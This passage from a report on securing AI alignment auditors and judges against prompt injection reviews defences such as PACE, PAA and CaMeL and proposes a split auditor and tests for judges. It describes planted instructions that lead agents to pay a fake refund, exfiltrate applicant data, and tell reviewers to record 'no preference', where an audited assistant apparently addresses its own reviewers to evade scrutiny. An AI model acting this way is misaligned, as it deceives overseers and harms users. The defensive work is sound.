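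Li and colleagues describe a strict version of PACE with a conditional guarantee, but all their experiments used a looser version, which can let a blocked call through if the user's request authorised it. They had good reason to loosen it, because in a smaller experiment with Qwen, the test for dangerous data flows, used alone, cut task completion on AgentDojo from 76.8% to 13.6%. Even the looser version halved completion on that experiment's AgentDyn tasks, from 66.7% to 33.3%. On another benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded 30.8% of the time with PACE in place.

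Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test. The attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%. PACE's checks don't use a language model, so they add no model calls of their own. The main drawback is that somebody has to describe every tool and its effects in advance, because PACE blocks any call it has no description for.

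All 30 cases involved actions that the user hadn't authorised. The company has authorised its auditor to record "no preference", so PACE would have no basis for blocking that action.

### Checking an action against its history

The attacks collected in *Blocking at the Boundary* are closer to the comment about management approval. In one, a refund agent read a planted note claiming that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order number, amount and payee against genuine records, treated the note as true and paid another $3,612.59. It reported the payment as a correction. The agent had permission to issue refunds, and it had to read the kind of record that contained the note.

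The paper proposes Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), a checker that reviews an action before it takes effect. PAA receives the original task, the recorded history and the pending action. A model splits the action into parts, such as the payee, the amount and the decision to pay. For each part, it identifies what supplied the value and what led the agent to choose it, and quotes the relevant passages. Ordinary code then checks that the quotations appear in the record.

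PAA blocks the action only if text an attacker could have written changed it in an important way that the task didn't justify. That text must also have either acted as an unauthorised instruction or contradicted other evidence. Copying an amount from the planted note would be normal use of data, but treating the note as a reason to pay was not.

The researchers collected 479 successful attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and paired each with a run without the attack. This gave them 3,112 actions to judge, of which 1,140 should have been blocked. They compared PAA with three existing checkers and tried all of them with two models, except AgentDoG, which has its own.

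| Checker and model | Attacks caught, Claude Code | False blocks, Claude Code | Attacks caught, Codex | False blocks, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
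| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 19.6% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| AgentDoG | 40.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

The table is somewhat unfair to ARGUS and VIGIL, which don't check final messages and so let all of them through. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with GPT-5.5 caught 90.4% of the attacks on Codex, compared with 77.3% for PAA, but it blocked 38.7% of harmless calls, compared with 14.5% for PAA.

A false-block rate of 6% to 8% adds up over a whole run. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA would have withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of runs that contained no attack. These figures come from replaying recordings, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a block.

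PAA caught the smallest share of attacks in code review, the scenario most like reading a repository for the Halden audit. It caught between 33% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the agent. In about a third of the misses, it failed to trace the planted text to the action, typically because it didn't connect a final message with a corrupted report earlier in the run. PAA also can't catch a false claim presented as ordinary data unless other visible evidence contradicts it. If no other file shows whether management approved Halden, PAA has nothing to compare the comment with. PAA also relies on a model that reads the planted text, and nobody has measured how easily an attacker could mislead that model.

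### Why an auditor can't simply plan first

Researchers tested CaMeL, PACE and PAA on agents that do office and coding work, not on alignment auditors such as Petri's. Using them in an audit is still a proposal, and auditing differs from office work in important ways.

An auditor chooses its next question based on the last answer. If the assistant says it picked Halden's library for speed, the auditor should ask about a small project where speed doesn't matter. If the assistant gives no reason, the auditor should roll back and mention the free alternatives. A plan written in advance could include both branches, but it couldn't include a branch for a reason nobody anticipated. CaMeL's results on AgentDyn suggest how much an auditor could lose by planning in advance.

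Filters have a different drawback, because suspicious text is part of an auditor's evidence. A filter that silently deleted the assistant's message to its reviewers would make the assistant look innocent. If the filter rejected the whole transcript, a target could avoid a bad score just by including suspicious text.

Bicakci proposes a better method for a model that scores grant applications, which faces a similar problem because applicants write the text it reads. The software converts each document to plain visible text, records anything suspicious in a separate report, and keeps hashes of the original and converted versions. The logistics company could likewise replace a suspicious passage with a numbered marker in the judge's copy, keep the original in the log, and have the judge score both versions. If the two scores differ by more than repeat scores of the same transcript normally do,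 an engineer should read the passage. A run with an unresolved passage should count as inconclusive, not as a pass.

Text can also turn from data into an instruction when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent handled the database text as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything it received as a trusted request and emailed the data to the attacker.

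Such failures were rare in the benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% when untrusted values travelled between agents in a separate channel. The system completed somewhat fewer tasks with the separate channel, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

The same thing could happen in an audit that runs in waves. If the assistant's text influences one of the reviewing agent's suggestions, and the harness puts that suggestion in the next seed instruction, the assistant has helped write the instructions for its own audit.

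### A split auditor for the Halden case

The company could adapt CaMeL's separation by using one model to read replies and another to plan the audit, while still allowing the plan to change after every reply. The reading model would have no tools and would fill in a short form about each reply. The planning model would receive only these forms, not the text of the replies.

| Field | Permitted values | Example |
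|---|---|---|
| Message | A number from the log | 14 |
| Library chosen | Halden, either free library, none, other | Halden |
| Reason given | User's request, already in the project, speed, none, other | Speed |
| Quotation | Exact words from that message | Kept from the planner |
| Text addressed to a reviewer | Yes or no | Yes |

One turn of the audit would go as follows:

1. The harness logs the assistant's reply and gives it to the reader, along with a fixed set of questions.
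2. The reader returns the form.
3. A program rejects any value that isn't on the list and checks that the quoted words appear in message 14. It also reads the import statements in the assistant's code, and if they name a different library, it corrects the form and alerts an engineer.
4. The planner receives the form without the quotation. It sees that the assistant chose Halden for speed and decides to ask about a small project next.
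5. At the end of the audit, the harness copies the quotations from the log into the report, so that an engineer can read the evidence.

A comment telling reviewers to record no preference would reach the reader but not the planner. The reader might still obey it and report that the assistant chose no library, so the program checks the imports itself. The program would also catch an invented quotation, but it wouldn't detect that the reader had misunderstood a genuine one or left out a revealing sentence. PAA's quotation check has the same weakness.

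Planted text could also steer the planner indirectly, by influencing which values the reader chooses. This could lead to the wrong next question, but it couldn't make the planner open a file or run a command that it wouldn't otherwise have considered. The approval policy and sandbox would still limit the planner's actions.

Petri also needs a part that invents the web shop's files and the developer's messages, and this part has to read what the assistant has written. The company could use a third model for this, with no tools and no role in the verdict. Planted text might cause this model to have the imaginary developer ask for Halden by name, which would spoil the test, so a program should check each message for the name before it goes out.

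The split could even reduce token use. Over 30 turns with the long-winded assistant from the earlier budget example, an ordinary auditor would read about 2.3 million tokens. If the reader saw only the latest reply, and each form added 50 tokens to the planner's history, the reader and planner would together read about 300,000 tokens, not counting their fixed instructions or the third model. But a reader that saw only one reply at a time would miss anything that developed gradually, and one that reread the whole conversation each turn would use at least as many tokens as the ordinary auditor.

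The greater drawback is that the split limits what the auditor can discover. One AuditBench model became peppier as a conversation went on, and a form about libraries has no field for recording that. An "other" value helps only if an engineer reads the reply behind it. The split therefore suits a specific suspicion, such as favouritism towards Halden, much better than an open-ended search. A company that wants both could use an ordinary auditor with narrow permissions to look for leads, then a split auditor to confirm them.

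### Protecting the judge

The judge is easier to protect than the auditor because it doesn't have to act on what it reads. The company can also move some of the scoring from the judge to a program that reads the code without running it. This program can check whether the assistant's code imports Halden's library, and comments in the repository can't change its result. It has to detect less obvious forms too, such as a library listed only in a configuration file. The judge would still have to decide whether the assistant gave a good reason.

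Several different judges are better than one for that decision. The three-model committee in INFUSE is an example, although it was tested on recognising attacks, not on scoring an audit.

Suppose a planted instruction fools each of three judges 20% of the time. If they fail independently, it fools a majority in about 10% of cases and all three in 0.8%. Having an engineer read every transcript on which the judges disagree is therefore safer than taking a majority vote. But if the instruction fools all three on the same transcripts, the extra judges triple the cost and add no protection. Judges from different developers are less likely to share weaknesses, but they may still share some.

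Human review also has to cover transcripts with low scores for bad behaviour. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is useful, but it misses any whose scores were lowered by a planted instruction. If planted text has affected 5 of 200 transcripts, an engineer who reads 20 at random has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and needs to read about 90 for a 95% chance. It is more efficient to search the log for text addressed to reviewers, read those transcripts first and then add a random sample of the rest. Geng and colleagues had people check 100 random verdicts from their own judge and found 98% of them correct, but a judge with that overall accuracy could still be wrong about the few transcripts an attacker cares about.

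The company can measure the judge's susceptibility directly by planting harmless instructions. This is also a proposal, but it needs no new audits. An engineer takes 60 finished transcripts and adds a line to each, asking the reader to use the word "heron" in its written justification. She puts the line in an assistant's reply in some transcripts and in a tool result or file in others. A program then counts the justifications that contain the word. If none do in 60 independent trials, the judge probably obeys this kind of instruction less than 5% of the time.

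A judge might use an odd word on request but refuse to change a score, or ignore the word and change the score. The company therefore also needs the paired test described earlier, with an instruction about the score. The engineer should look at individual changes as well as the average. If the instruction lowered only three of the 60 scores, each from 8 to 2, the average would fall by just 0.3 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. She should also test instructions that ask for a worse score, because a competitor of the vendor might plant those.

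A judge that resists one set of injected instructions may still follow them when they are reworded. A tester should therefore rewrite the instructions that failed to sway the judge and try again for an agreed number of rounds, and the company should report that number with the result. The company should also repeat the test whenever it changes the judge model or the rubric, since even rewording the judge's prompt can change its resistance.
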